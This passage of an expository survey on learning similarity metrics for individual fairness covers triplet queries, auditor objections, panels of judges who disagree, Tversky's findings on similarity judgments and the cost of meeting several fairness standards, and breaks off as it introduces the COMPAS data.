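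The lower limits come from the triangle inequality, the rule that going between two points by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Rosa is 0.5 from Elif and 0.2 from Dev, so Dev and Elif must be at least 0.3 apart. The same rule gives the upper limits, which are capped at 1 because d cannot exceed 1. If α is 0.1, the procedure rounds Finn's distance from Rosa down to 0.5, which puts him at distance 0 from Elif and 0.3 from Dev. Rounding can also widen the gap between two people if it lowers one person's distance more than the other's, but never by more than α. A regulator who wants no overstatement can subtract α from every gap.

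### What understating distances costs

The submetric is safe because it is strict, but it can be much stricter than the judge intended. Elif and Finn are about equally far from Rosa, but perhaps for opposite reasons. The judge might consider them as different as two people can be, yet the bank would have to keep their chances of a loan within 0.05 of each other. A submetric that sets every distance to 0 is safe but useless. Ilvento therefore also measures how many pairs keep a reasonable fraction of their true distance.

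A submetric can also contradict the judge's comparisons. The judge may say that one person is more similar to a second than to a third, while the distances from Rosa imply the reverse. Individual fairness still holds, because it only limits how differently people may be treated. But Ilvento points out that the contradiction may matter in taxation, for example, where most people would object to taxing the richest and the poorest at one rate and the middle class at another.

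Adding representatives recovers some of the lost distance. If the judge also measures everyone from Finn, the distance between Elif and Finn is known directly. For each pair, the method keeps the largest distance that any representative gives. This never overstates the true distance, because none of the representatives' estimates do. Ilvento calculates how many randomly chosen representatives are enough, which depends on how tightly people cluster. In one of her illustrations, 31 per cent of people have at least 4 per cent of the population within a distance of 0.1. By her formula, such a population needs about 156 representatives for the method to succeed 95 per cent of the time.

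Sorting 1,000 people around each of those 156 representatives could take about 1.4 million triplet queries, nearly three times the number of pairs. Even then, the guarantee that a pair keeps half its distance would cover no pairs, because it applies only to pairs more than 1.2 apart and the scale stops at 1. A useful guarantee would need people to cluster more tightly than in this example. Ilvento describes her bounds as conservative and suggests choosing each new representative in light of the earlier ones. She also expects real judges to be easier to learn from than the worst case. Someone comparing college applicants cannot hold two whole files in mind, and probably reduces each to a few qualities such as talent and work ethic. If so, a few well-chosen representatives may be enough.

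The sorted list covers only people the judge has considered. To extend it to new applicants, Ilvento assumes that a learning algorithm can predict from someone's recorded features whether they are within a given distance of r. Unlike researchers who use a Mahalanobis distance, she assumes no particular formula for d. If the prediction fails, the records may lack whatever the judge was responding to. Ilvento writes that automating sensitive decisions should be "a privilege and not a right", and she thinks a person may have to keep making the decisions in such cases.

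### A judge who cannot always tell

Ilvento assumes a judge who is fair-minded, knows the subject and has no explicit biases. The judge never changes their mind during the questioning, gives numbers that match their triplet answers, and can tell a distance of 0.500 from one of 0.501. If there are several judges, Ilvento assumes they agree on everything, an assumption that later work on panels drops.

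She relaxes the last of these by letting the judge say that a comparison is "too close to call". The judge always says so when two distances differ by less than some limit, α_L, and always answers correctly when they differ by more than a larger limit, α_H. In between, the judge may do either. The numerical distances the judge gives may be wrong by up to α_H in either direction.

This judge has less to do, because the procedure treats people the judge cannot tell apart as equally far from r. If α_L is 0.05, there are about 20 distinguishable positions between 0 and 1, so the judge has to state about 20 numbers however many people there are. But the resulting submetric can overstate distances by up to 4α_H, which is 0.4 when α_H is 0.1. If a cautious regulator subtracted 0.4 from every distance, Dev, Elif and Finn would be at distance 0 from one another, and the bank would have to treat all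 three identically. The regulator therefore has to choose between allowing some unfair gaps and imposing a much stricter rule.

### A judge who makes random errors

Even in the relaxed version, the judge never gives a wrong answer to a triplet query. Olson and colleagues allow wrong answers, and they also dispense with numerical questions. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons that AI developers also use when training systems on human preferences. When the judge says whether A is more similar to B or to C, the probability of answering B is

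exp(d(A, C)²) / [exp(d(A, B)²) + exp(d(A, C)²)].

The judge is more likely to choose the nearer person, especially when the two distances are very different. If B is 0.5 from A and C is 1 from A, the judge chooses B 68 per cent of the time. If the distances are 1 and 2, the figure is 95 per cent.

Olson and colleagues assume that d is a Mahalanobis distance whose table of weights, K, boils down to a few combinations of features. Their algorithm estimates K in two stages. The first uses a method called Rank Centrality. For each person, it sets up a random walk among all the others that tends to drift toward people the judge considers farther away, so the time that the walk spends at each person indicates how far away they are. These rough distances give a first estimate of K. The second stage adjusts the weights step by step to make the judge's actual answers more probable. From an arbitrary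 starting point this adjustment need not converge quickly, but Olson and colleagues proved that the first stage gets close enough to the truth for the second to work well. After T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first term vanishes after a few steps, so the error depends mainly on the number of people. Doubling that number halves the second term. But the proof assumes the judge answers a fixed share of all possible triplet queries, so doubling the number of people also requires eight times as many answers.

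In their simulations, Olson and colleagues used artificial datasets of 120 people with 20 features each. They included half of all possible triplets, which meant about 840,000 answers for only 7,140 pairs. A person answering one question every ten seconds would need more than 2,300 hours. Olson and colleagues had a computer generate the answers from a randomly drawn K, even in the tests that used real records on employment, credit, diabetes and other subjects. The algorithm came close to the true K, as the theorem predicts when the judge behaves exactly as the model assumes. The simulations could not test whether people behave that way.

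Olson and colleagues then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and checked it against the true one. On an averaged measure of fairness, the results under the two metrics differed by less than 1 per cent in 13 of 14 datasets, and by about 6 per cent in the other. They also measured the worst pair, which is closer to the original definition of individual fairness because that definition applies to every pair. In one artificial dataset, the largest gap in treatment relative to distance was about 14 under the estimated metric and 26 under the true one. On the credit card data, it was 2.5 under the estimated metric and 0.9 under the true one. Olson and colleagues regard the worst-pair figure as unstable, because a tiny error in a very small distance can change it greatly. But individual fairness is mainly meant to protect very similar people, and an auditor who used only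 the estimated metric could badly misjudge how they had been treated.

### How the judge's consistency sets the scale

Triplet answers (is B or C closer to A?) from a judge who never errs show the order of distances but not their scale. Random errors don't determine the scale either. A judge who often hesitates between B and C presumably finds them about equally far from A, but the error rate depends on both how careful the judge is and how far apart the people are, and the model cannot separate the two.

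Suppose a judge has consistency β, so that the probability of answering B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−β[d(A, C)² − d(A, B)²])).

Olson and colleagues use this model with β set to 1. For any other value, multiplying every distance by √β and setting β back to 1 gives exactly the same probabilities, so no number of triplet answers can distinguish the two descriptions. An algorithm that assumes β is 1 will therefore learn distances of √β × d. As a result, a noisier judge leads to smaller learned distances and a stricter fairness standard.

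Ben and Carla, from the loan example, have approval chances of 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose several judges all believe the two are 0.6 apart and differ only in consistency. The second column shows how often each judge answers correctly when B is 0.5 from A and C is 1 from A.

| Consistency β | Correct answers | Learned distance, Ben to Carla | Is a gap of 0.5 fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 1.2 | Yes |
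| 1 | 68% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.3 | No |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No |

All four judges hold the same view of Ben and Carla, but a bank would pass with the first two and fail with the other two. If a judge answers at random, the learned distances treat all applicants as identical, so the bank has to treat them alike. As a judge approaches perfect consistency, the learned distances grow without limit and the rule stops restricting the bank.

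The model also fits poorly with a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose B is identical to A and C is as different from A as anyone can be. With β at 1, the judge would still choose C as more similar to A 27 per cent of the time. A real judge would surely do better. A judge who was right 95 per cent of the time on this question would produce distances of up to 1.7, and the rule would then give no protection to any two people more than about 0.58 apart in the judge's own view.

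The remedy is to set the scale separately. A few numerical answers of the kind Ilvento collects would be enough, if the judge can give them. Olson and colleagues define individual fairness with a multiplier on d, which someone could adjust to correct the scale. But whoever sets the multiplier decides how much inequality of treatment the judge's comparisons permit, and the judge may have no say.

### Objecting to decisions instead of estimating distances

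A judge can also supply the scale by reacting to actual decisions. If the judge objects that Ben's chance of a loan is 0.5 higher than Carla's, the distance d between them must be less than 0.5. If the judge accepts a gap of 0.1 between Ana and Ben, their distance must be at least 0.1. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) designed an algorithm that uses such objections, for a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot state a metric.

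Gillen and colleagues' algorithm makes decisions in rounds. In each round a group of k people arrives, and the algorithm assigns each a probability of selection and draws one. The judge then names every pair whose probabilities differ by more than d allows, without saying by how much. The algorithm also observes how well the selected person turned out. Each objection or failure to object rules out some of the metrics the judge could be using. If the algorithm always acted on a metric near the middle of those remaining, every mistake would eliminate a good share of them. But to maximize reward, it would have to act on the most permissive metric still possible, and mistakes there may eliminate very little. The algorithm manages both to narrow down the metrics and to earn a high reward, provided that d is a Mahalanobis distance and that the expected reward from each person is a weighted sum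 of their features.

With p features and a tolerance of ε on top of d, the number of rounds containing a serious violation is at most a constant times

k²p² log(p/ε).

For two people at distance 0, ε is the largest gap allowed. With ten people per round, ten features and ε at 0.01, the expression gives a limit of about 69,000 rounds. Making ε ten times smaller raises the limit only to about 92,000, and for a fixed ε it does not grow however long the algorithm runs. The algorithm also earns less while it learns than the best policy that is fair throughout. For that total loss to grow only with roughly the square root of the number of rounds, ε has to shrink in proportion to one over that number. The limit on violations then grows, but only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

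These are strong guarantees, but the violations from which the algorithm learns harm real applicants. The rule also applies only within a round. Two identical people who apply on different days may be treated very differently, because Gillen and colleagues didn't want decisions the algorithm made before it knew anything about d to keep it from improving. They also show that requiring fairness across rounds would make it impossible to keep both the violations and the loss in performance low.

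The judge must still find every violation, however small. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022) ask much less of the judge in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, first released in 2020. Their judge names one unfairly treated pair per round, and only when the gap exceeds d by more than a tolerance. They assume only that d is symmetric and never negative. It need not be a Mahalanobis distance or obey the triangle inequality, and it can change from one round to the next.

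Their algorithm does this without estimating d. When the judge objects to a pair, it adds copies of both people to the training data, marking the better-treated person as a refusal and the worse-treated person as an approval. It then passes the data to an ordinary learning algorithm, which pulls the two scores together. With ten people per round and a margin of 0.1 between the gap that counts as fair and the gap the judge can detect, the theory requires 110 copies of each person.

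The weaker assumptions give a weaker guarantee, since the number of rounds with a violation can now grow with the square root of the total number of rounds. With the same figures and 1,000 possible decision rules, the bound allows violations in about 32 per cent of a million rounds and about 3 per cent of 100 million. Actual performance could be much better, but a bank with a few thousand applicants would learn little from the theorem. When applicants come at random from a fixed population, Bechavod and colleagues also show that the average of the policies used is fair for most pairs. The share of exceptions shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

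The 2022 revision corrects an error in an earlier proof and adds the assumption that, in the rounds without objections, some policy that is fair in every round does at least as well as the algorithm did. Without this assumption, the algorithm could offset many violations in some rounds with unusually accurate decisions in others. Bechavod and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when applicants are similar from round to round. Allowing d to change also weakens the guarantee, because the algorithm is compared only with policies that would have been fair in every round. If the judge's views shift enough, the only such policy may be to give everyone the same chance.

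Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, allow almost any d, but their guarantee holds only on average. A panel gives distances for a random sample of pairs, and these distances may be inaccurate as long as the errors average out to zero. For each of many sets of pairs, the average gap in treatment is then at most the average distance plus a small allowance. How well this protects people depends on the sets. If one racial group has better credit than another on average, and the only set compares the whole of one group with the whole of the other, a lender could rank unqualified members of the first above qualified members of the second. Kim and colleagues therefore use a very large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out. The number of distances required grows only with the logarithm of the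 number of sets, though it also rises as the smallest set makes up a smaller share of all pairs. If the pairs in a set are close together, the average protects most of them. With an average distance of 0.01 and an allowance of 0.04, at least three quarters of the pairs are treated fairly to within 0.2. The remaining quarter may include anyone, and applicants cannot tell whether they are in it.

### How people judge similarity

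All these methods assume that d(x, y) equals d(y, x), and most also assume the triangle inequality. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned both assumptions as descriptions of human judgment. He observed that statements of similarity have a direction. People say that an ellipse is like a circle, or that a son resembles his father, but seldom the reverse. He reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

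Tversky explained this by treating each object as a collection of features instead of a point in space. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

Here f measures the prominence of the features that a and b share, those that only a has and those that only b has, and θ, α and β are their respective weights (α and β are unrelated to the error and consistency above). If people give more weight to the distinctive features of whatever they mention first, α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 5, North Korea's distinctive features are worth 2 and China's are worth 6. If θ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 2.8, but China's similarity to North Korea is 1.6.

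The main experimental evidence came from a study that Tversky and Itamar Gati published in 1978, described in *Asymmetries of comparison* (Aguilar and Medin, 1999). The study used 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. One group rated how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one, and another group rated the same pairs in reverse. Ratings were significantly higher when the more prominent country came second.

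Aguilar and Medin expected to extend this result but could not reproduce it. They had 84 students rate the similarity of pairs of animals and countries on a scale from 1 to 9, again with different people rating each direction. When the students saw only animals and countries, the average for countries was 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other, and for animals it was 4.88 in both. Asking about similarity in a specified respect, such as size, made no difference. This version of the question is the closest to individual fairness, in which similarity is always for a particular task. A second experiment with other materials also found no asymmetry in the ratings, although some other measures did show one. The ratings did become asymmetric when the same people judged both directions.

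The assumption of symmetry is therefore less doubtful than Tversky's paper alone suggests, at least for ratings. A researcher using Ilvento's method could reduce the risk further by always putting the representative in the same position in the question. But with several representatives, the judge will compare some pairs in both directions, which is the condition in which Aguilar and Medin found asymmetry. Ilvento worries more about anchoring, in which a judge who compares hundreds of people with the same person lets that person influence every answer.

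The wording of the question can also matter. According to Aguilar and Medin, Tversky presented people with 20 sets of four countries, each containing a prominent pair, such as East and West Germany, and a less prominent one, such as Sri Lanka and Nepal. People judged the prominent pair more similar when asked about similarity and more different when asked about difference. In the contrast model, people attend more to shared features when asked about similarity and to distinctive features when asked about difference, and familiar countries have more of both. Job applicants with long careers may have more of both than recent graduates. If so, a metric learned by asking "who is more similar?" could place two experienced applicants close together, while one learned by asking "who is more different?" could place them far apart.

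Tversky also argued that similarity depends on what else is being considered, because people group the available objects and then see those in the same group as more alike. This would be a problem for triplet queries, where the answer about A and B could depend on the choice of C, and for sorting procedures, which compare each person with a different set of others. The evidence for a large effect is weak. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes a 2014 replication by Evers and Lakens as mixed. Evers and Lakens found an average effect of 4.75 per cent, but no sign of a remaining effect after controlling for another explanation.

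None of these studies asked people to compare loan applicants or defendants. Countries and animals are familiar, and people rate them casually. A trained judge with a clear task might be more consistent, or might be much less sure how to answer.

### When the triangle inequality fails

Tversky borrowed an example from William James to cast doubt on the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. He acknowledged that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality, because that would require distances that can be added, and people's ratings may reveal only an order. A judge comparing applicants could easily produce the same pattern, finding one applicant similar to a second because of their work history and the second similar to a third because of their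 education, but not finding the first similar to the third.

Suppose the judge puts x at 0.9 from the representative, y at 0.1 from the representative, and x and y at 0.3 from each other. If these distances satisfied the triangle inequality, x would be at most 0.4 from the representative. Ilvento's formula gives |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8 as the distance between x and y, so the bank could give y an 80 per cent chance of a loan and refuse x outright. The judge would have allowed a gap of only 0.3, so the submetric is no longer safe. The bank could not detect the problem from the judge's answers about the representative.

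Adding representatives makes this worse. The method keeps the largest distance that any of them gives, so a single overstatement is enough to weaken a pair's protection, and each new representative adds another chance of one. A researcher can check for overstatements by asking the judge directly about a sample of pairs and comparing the answers with the submetric. Dwork and colleagues did not require d to obey the triangle inequality, so a judge's distances can violate it and still fit their definition.

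The methods differ in how much a failure of the triangle inequality affects them.

| Method | What the judge supplies | Assumed form of d | Effect if the triangle inequality fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilvento | Triplet answers and some distances | Obeys the triangle inequality | May permit gaps that the judge would reject |
| Olson and colleagues | Triplet answers with random errors | Mahalanobis distance | Cannot match all of the judge's distances |
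| Gillen and colleagues | Every unfairly treated pair | Mahalanobis distance | The limit on violations no longer applies |
| Bechavod and colleagues | One unfairly treated pair per round | Symmetric and never negative | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Noisy distances for random pairs | Symmetric and never negative | None |

The last two methods tolerate the widest range of human judgment, but they produce a decision rule and no metric. A regulator could publish only the judge's objections or the sampled distances instead of the public metric Dwork wanted. An applicant usually couldn't learn from them how similar the judge considered the applicant to someone else.

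## Theorems about combining judges who disagree

A regulator who lets one judge define similarity has to defend that judge's opinions to everyone they affect. Several judges may reflect a society's views better, but they will sometimes disagree, and a bank needs a single limit on how differently it may treat two applicants. Combining conflicting opinions into such limits is mathematically easy, but every method gives some judges more influence than others, and some methods produce a standard that no judge holds.

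### Why judges disagree

The simplest approach is to treat disagreement as random error around a single true metric, as Olson and colleagues do. Suppose 100 experts say whether applicant A is more similar to B or to C, and 70 choose B. Even if each expert is certain, the model treats their answers like those of one hesitant judge who chooses B 70 per cent of the time. It would infer that A's squared distance from C exceeds A's squared distance from B by about 0.85. If the experts split evenly, the model would place B and C equally far from A, although none of the experts believes this.

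Ilvento's theorems set disagreement aside, but she expects real judges to disagree and calls the potential for disagreement "a feature, not a bug". The possible causes she lists include differences in how much judges know about the subject, the lack of a settled view in society of who is similar for the task, a person's mistake, and a misleading display of the data. The right response depends on the cause. A regulator might choose a judge because she understands a group of applicants whom the other judges know little about, and outvoting her would then discard that knowledge. Where society has no settled view, Ilvento thinks a fair procedure may be preferable to a metric.

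For small disagreements she suggests minmerge, which gives each pair the smallest distance that any judge gives it. If three judges put Ana and Ben 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 apart, minmerge puts them 0.10 apart, and a bank that respects this limit satisfies all three judges. Keeping the largest distance, as Ilvento's algorithm does with measurements from a single judge, would be unsafe here because it would overstate the distance for every judge who gave a smaller one.

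Ilvento has in mind judges who rank people in the same order and differ only in their numbers, "after any necessary scaling". If one judge says 0.2 wherever another says 0.4, they may hold the same view and use the scale differently, or the first may want the bank to treat people more equally. Rescaling the first judge's answers assumes they hold the same view.

When judges disagree strongly, Ilvento wants them to discuss the case, perhaps with outsiders. She hopes people will agree more easily about two particular applicants than about hypothetical cases or group statistics, though she does not test this.

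Ilvento also leaves open who the judges should be, beyond requiring that they be fair-minded. This includes whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias. She regards these as philosophical, policy and social questions that she cannot answer with her mathematics. She suggests learning a separate submetric from each judge and merging them afterwards, so that a regulator can add or remove a judge, or change the merging rule, without repeating the rest. The drawback is that judges can no longer share the questions among themselves, so ten judges would have to answer ten times as many questions in total as one judge.

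### Counting objections

Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, resolve disagreements among a panel of judges by counting objections. Each judge objects to a pair of applicants if the bank's treatment of the two differs by more than that judge's own distance between them plus a fixed slack. The difference counts as a violation if the share of judges who object is at least q, the consensus share.

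Suppose five judges rate the distance between two loan applicants as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The bank gives one applicant a chance of approval 0.4 higher than the other's, and the slack is 0.05. The judges who chose 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 object, because 0.4 exceeds each of their distances by more than 0.05. They are three of the five judges, so this is a violation for any q up to 0.6.

| Consensus share q | Objections needed | Distance of the deciding judge | Largest gap allowed |
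|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

At q = 0.2 any one judge can veto the bank's decision, so the strictest judge sets the limit, as in minmerge. At q = 1 a veto requires every judge to agree, so the most lenient judge sets the limit.

For any one pair, a single judge decides whether the gap is a violation. As the gap widens, the judges object in order from strictest to most lenient, and the gap becomes a violation when the last objection needed arrives. Bechavod and Roth call the judge who makes that objection the "representative" auditor. If a violation requires objections from a fraction q of the m judges, this is the judge in position qm, rounded up. A different judge may decide the next pair. One judge may be stricter than another about Ana and Ben but more lenient about Ben and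 Carla, in which case neither is stricter overall.

This result lets algorithms designed for one judge work with a panel, because the panel objects to the same pairs as an imaginary judge who takes each distance from whichever member decides that pair. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, extends the result to any rule that considers each pair separately and never lets an extra objection cancel a violation. For example, a regulator could give a civil rights organisation one of five seats on the panel and count a violation whenever its representative or any four judges object. If she puts the applicants 0.3 apart, she decides the case. If she puts them 0.7 apart, the other four object at smaller gaps, and the judge at 0.5 decides. The result assumes that each judge compares the gap with one fixed distance, so it fails if a judge rejects a gap of 0.3 between two applicants but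 accepts a gap of 0.4 between them.

Judging on a panel can also take more work than judging alone. A single judge, or a panel member with a veto, needs to name only one unfairly treated pair. Bechavod points out that members without a veto have to report every objection they have. Suppose three judges all object to the gap between Ana and Carla, and each also objects to a different second pair. If each judge reports only the second pair, the panel records one objection to each of three pairs and misses the violation they all agree on. With ten applicants in a round, each judge may have to consider all 45 pairs.

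### What the guarantees leave to whoever appoints the panel

Bechavod and Roth also address the problem that a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Their algorithm counts half an error for every applicant the bank refuses, a full error for every borrower who defaults and none for a borrower who repays. This preserves the ranking of decision rules by accuracy without requiring the bank to know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

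They compare the algorithm with the most accurate policy that would have satisfied the panel in every round with slightly less slack. Over T rounds, both the number of rounds with a violation and the shortfall in accuracy grow no faster than T^(4/5). The share of rounds with a violation therefore shrinks toward zero, but reducing the bound on it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds. This algorithm must track every decision rule the bank might use, which is impractical when there are many. For a faster algorithm the exponent is 41/45, and a tenfold reduction takes about 180 billion times as many rounds. Bechavod later lowered the exponent for fast algorithms to 5/6, which means a million times as many rounds. If the bank learns the outcome for everyone, the exponent falls to 3/4, which means 10,000 times as many. As with one judge, no lender will see enough applicants for these worst-case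 guarantees to protect those applicants.

The guarantees hold for any panel, because the formal model lets an adversary appoint new judges in every round. They apply equally to a panel of the bank's own managers and to one that applicants elect. Bechavod and Roth argue that people will find it much easier to agree on a representative panel than on one judge, and that a well-chosen panel can reduce individual bias. A panel can limit the influence of one eccentric member but, like averaging, it cannot correct a bias that every member shares, whatever the value of q.

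The size of the panel also matters. Suppose each judge independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a particular gap. If every judge has a veto, a panel of five will find a violation 41 per cent of the time and a panel of 20 will find one 88 per cent of the time. A panel of five that decides by majority will find one less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone can therefore make the standard stricter by adding judges with vetoes, or more lenient by requiring a majority, without changing what any judge thinks.

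The judges' task is the same for every q, which Bechavod and Roth consider an advantage because the operator can reuse the judges' objections to explore different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Bechavod also describes the slack as a "lever" for the learner, which in the lending example is the bank. A bank that controlled q or the slack could make violations disappear without treating anyone differently. In the example with five judges, raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 would do this. Such control would give the bank back much of the influence that Dwork and colleagues wanted to take from it, so a regulator would have to fix both q and the slack before seeing the objections.

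### A standard that nobody holds

Even a panel that follows its rule can impose limits that no member wants. Suppose judge 1 puts applicants A and B 0.1 apart, judge 2 puts B and C 0.1 apart, and each puts every other pair 0.9 apart. Judge 1 may care about work history, which A and B share, and judge 2 about education, which B and C share.

| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Largest gap if either can object | Largest gap if both must object |
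|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each judge alone would let the bank give A a 90 per cent chance of a loan and C no chance. But if the bank has to satisfy both judges, B's chance must be within 0.1 of both A's and C's, so A's and C's chances can differ by at most 0.2. If C asks why A cannot do much better, the bank can point only to B. Minmerge has the same effect. It sets the distance between A and C at 0.9, but its other two distances limit the difference in their chances to 0.2.

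Majority voting can still set a stricter limit on a pair than any of the judges need to. For example, with four applicants in a line, each of three judges might consider a different neighbouring pair to be 0.9 apart and the other two neighbouring pairs to be 0.1 apart. Two of the three judges then place each neighbouring pair 0.1 apart, so by majority vote the first and last applicants can be at most 0.3 apart, even though all three judges could consistently have allowed those two a gap of 0.9.

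Requiring unanimity avoids the problem, provided that each judge's distances obey the triangle inequality. The limit for each pair is then the largest distance any judge gives, and the limits on other pairs never combine to imply a tighter one. But as the last column of the table shows, unanimity removes every protection that only one judge supports. A and B lose the limit judge 1 wanted, and B and C lose the one judge 2 wanted. A regulator therefore has to choose between imposing restrictions no judge asked for and losing protections that some judges consider essential.

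### How much scores have to change

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, calculates what it costs to satisfy several standards together. A standard here is a list of protected pairs, each with a tolerance ε. The cost of meeting it is the largest change the bank must make to anyone's existing score, when the bank chooses its changes to keep that figure as small as possible. If h(u) and h(v) are two people's existing scores, the cost is

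½ × the largest value of |h(u) − h(v)| − ρ(u, v) over all pairs,

or zero if no pair exceeds its limit. Here ρ(u, v) is the smallest total tolerance along any chain of protected pairs from u to v. It is capped at 1, and it equals 1 if no chain connects them. The half appears because the bank can move both scores toward each other.

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.45 and 0, and each judge's distance between two people is the largest gap allowed between their scores. To satisfy judge 1 alone, the bank must narrow the gap between A and B from 0.45 to 0.1, which it can do by changing each score by 0.175. Judge 2 alone requires the same change to B and C. To satisfy both judges, the bank must narrow the gap between A and C from 0.9 to 0.2, which means changing each of those scores by 0.35, twice as much.

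The multiple can grow with the number of people. In one of Shah's examples, five people have evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the tolerance is 0.05. One standard protects the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, and the other protects 2–3 and 4–5.

| Person | Existing score | Protecting 1–2 and 3–4 | Protecting 2–3 and 4–5 | Protecting all four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
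| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Largest change | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Applying either standard alone changes nobody's score by more than 0.1 and leaves the scores well spread out. Applying both requires a change of 0.4 and leaves all scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where they are little help in identifying who is likely to repay.

Shah proved that for n people, satisfying all the candidate standards at once takes at most n − 1 times the change that the most demanding single standard requires. If the bank can meet each standard separately with changes of at most a, then no protected pair exceeds its tolerance by more than 2a. The shortest chain between two people has at most n − 1 links, so the excess over the whole chain is at most 2(n − 1)a, and halving this gives the bound of (n − 1)a. The change never needs to exceed 0.5,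 because the bank can always give everyone a score of 0.5. The five-person example reaches the maximum multiple, n − 1 = 4.

An ordinary disagreement can produce such a case. Suppose each person in the line has one more unit of income or savings than the person before, with the increases alternating between the two. Both judges use a Mahalanobis distance and call two people similar if their squared distance is at most 1. One judge gives income a weight of 2/3 and savings a weight of 2, and the other reverses the weights. The first judge then calls two people similar if they differ only by one unit of income, and the second does so if they differ only by one unit of savings. Shah showed that judges who disagree in this way can produce the multiple n − 1 in a group of any size.

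Real applicants rarely form such a staircase, and Shah identifies two conditions that cap the multiple regardless of the number of people. One is a minimum tolerance. If every tolerance is at least 0.05, a chain of 20 links allows a gap of 1 and so restricts nothing. Only chains of up to 19 links matter, so the multiple is at most 19, even for 1,000 people. With a minimum of 0.25, it is at most 3.

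The other condition limits how spread out people's features are. It also requires that the standards compare all pairs, use the same tolerance for each and keep the weights on features below some maximum. If two people at opposite ends of a long chain are similar enough, the standard protects them directly and the chain has a shortcut. A limited space can hold only so many people without creating shortcuts. With two features, a maximum weight of 1 and no two people more than 1 unit apart, the multiple is at most 17. But this cap rises exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and the same limits, it is about 118,000, which is too high to be useful to a bank with a few thousand applicants.

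Scores may also have to change more when a regulator adopts a new standard but keeps the old one. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the old standard allows a gap of 1/3 between neighbours. A new panel allows only 1/6 between the first and second person and between the third and fourth. The bank could meet the new standard by moving each score by 1/12, but that would widen the middle gap to 1/2 and break the old rule. To meet both standards, it would have to move some scores by 1/6. In general, keeping the old standard multiplies the required change by at most half the number of people, rounded down. Ilvento is right that the other judges' answers can still be used when one judge is replaced, but the applicants' scores may still have to change a lot.

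### One unknown standard or several binding ones

How to interpret the loss from satisfying every standard depends on the situation. Sometimes only one standard applies, but the bank does not yet know which. Satisfying all the candidates is then a precaution that asking more questions can make unnecessary. In the five-person example, the bank could ask people repeatedly whether persons 1 and 2 are similar and whether persons 2 and 3 are. If the answers follow the statistical model that Shah assumes, the bank can learn from them which pairs the standard protects, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of people. The bank could then give both members of each protected pair the same score, which changes no score by more than 0.125 and requires no questions about tolerance. But getting within a fixed percentage of the minimum, 0.1, can require a number of answers about tolerances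 that grows with the square of the number of people.

At other times several standards are binding at once, perhaps because two communities both have a right to have theirs respected. The calculation is the same, and the bank must still change scores by 0.4. Asking more questions won't reduce that figure, because even a bank that knew both standards perfectly could reduce it only if someone had the authority to relax one of them. Shah writes that reconciling such obligations "remains a normative choice".

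If three judges on a panel object to a decision and two accept it, the two may have overlooked something in the file, and showing it to them could end the disagreement. They may also have seen everything and hold different values. Ilvento's list of causes includes both possibilities. The votes are the same either way, so only talking to the judges is likely to show which one applies.

A regulator might try to avoid the conflict by letting each community set the standard for its own members. Shah's framework allows this, with a separate metric and tolerance for each community, but Shah warns that rules about pairs within a community don't limit gaps between communities. A bank could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a 1, and both sets of judges would find that it had treated similar people alike.

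## Experiments with people judging criminal defendants

In three studies, researchers asked people to judge criminal defendants and used the answers to constrain an algorithm or to fit a metric d. All three studies used the same public records, but their questions were so different that a person with settled views could have given answers that seem to conflict from one study to another.

### The COMPAS data

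The records come from Broward County, Florida, where officials used a commercial tool called COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). It counted defendants as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Its two-year file covers 7,214 people.

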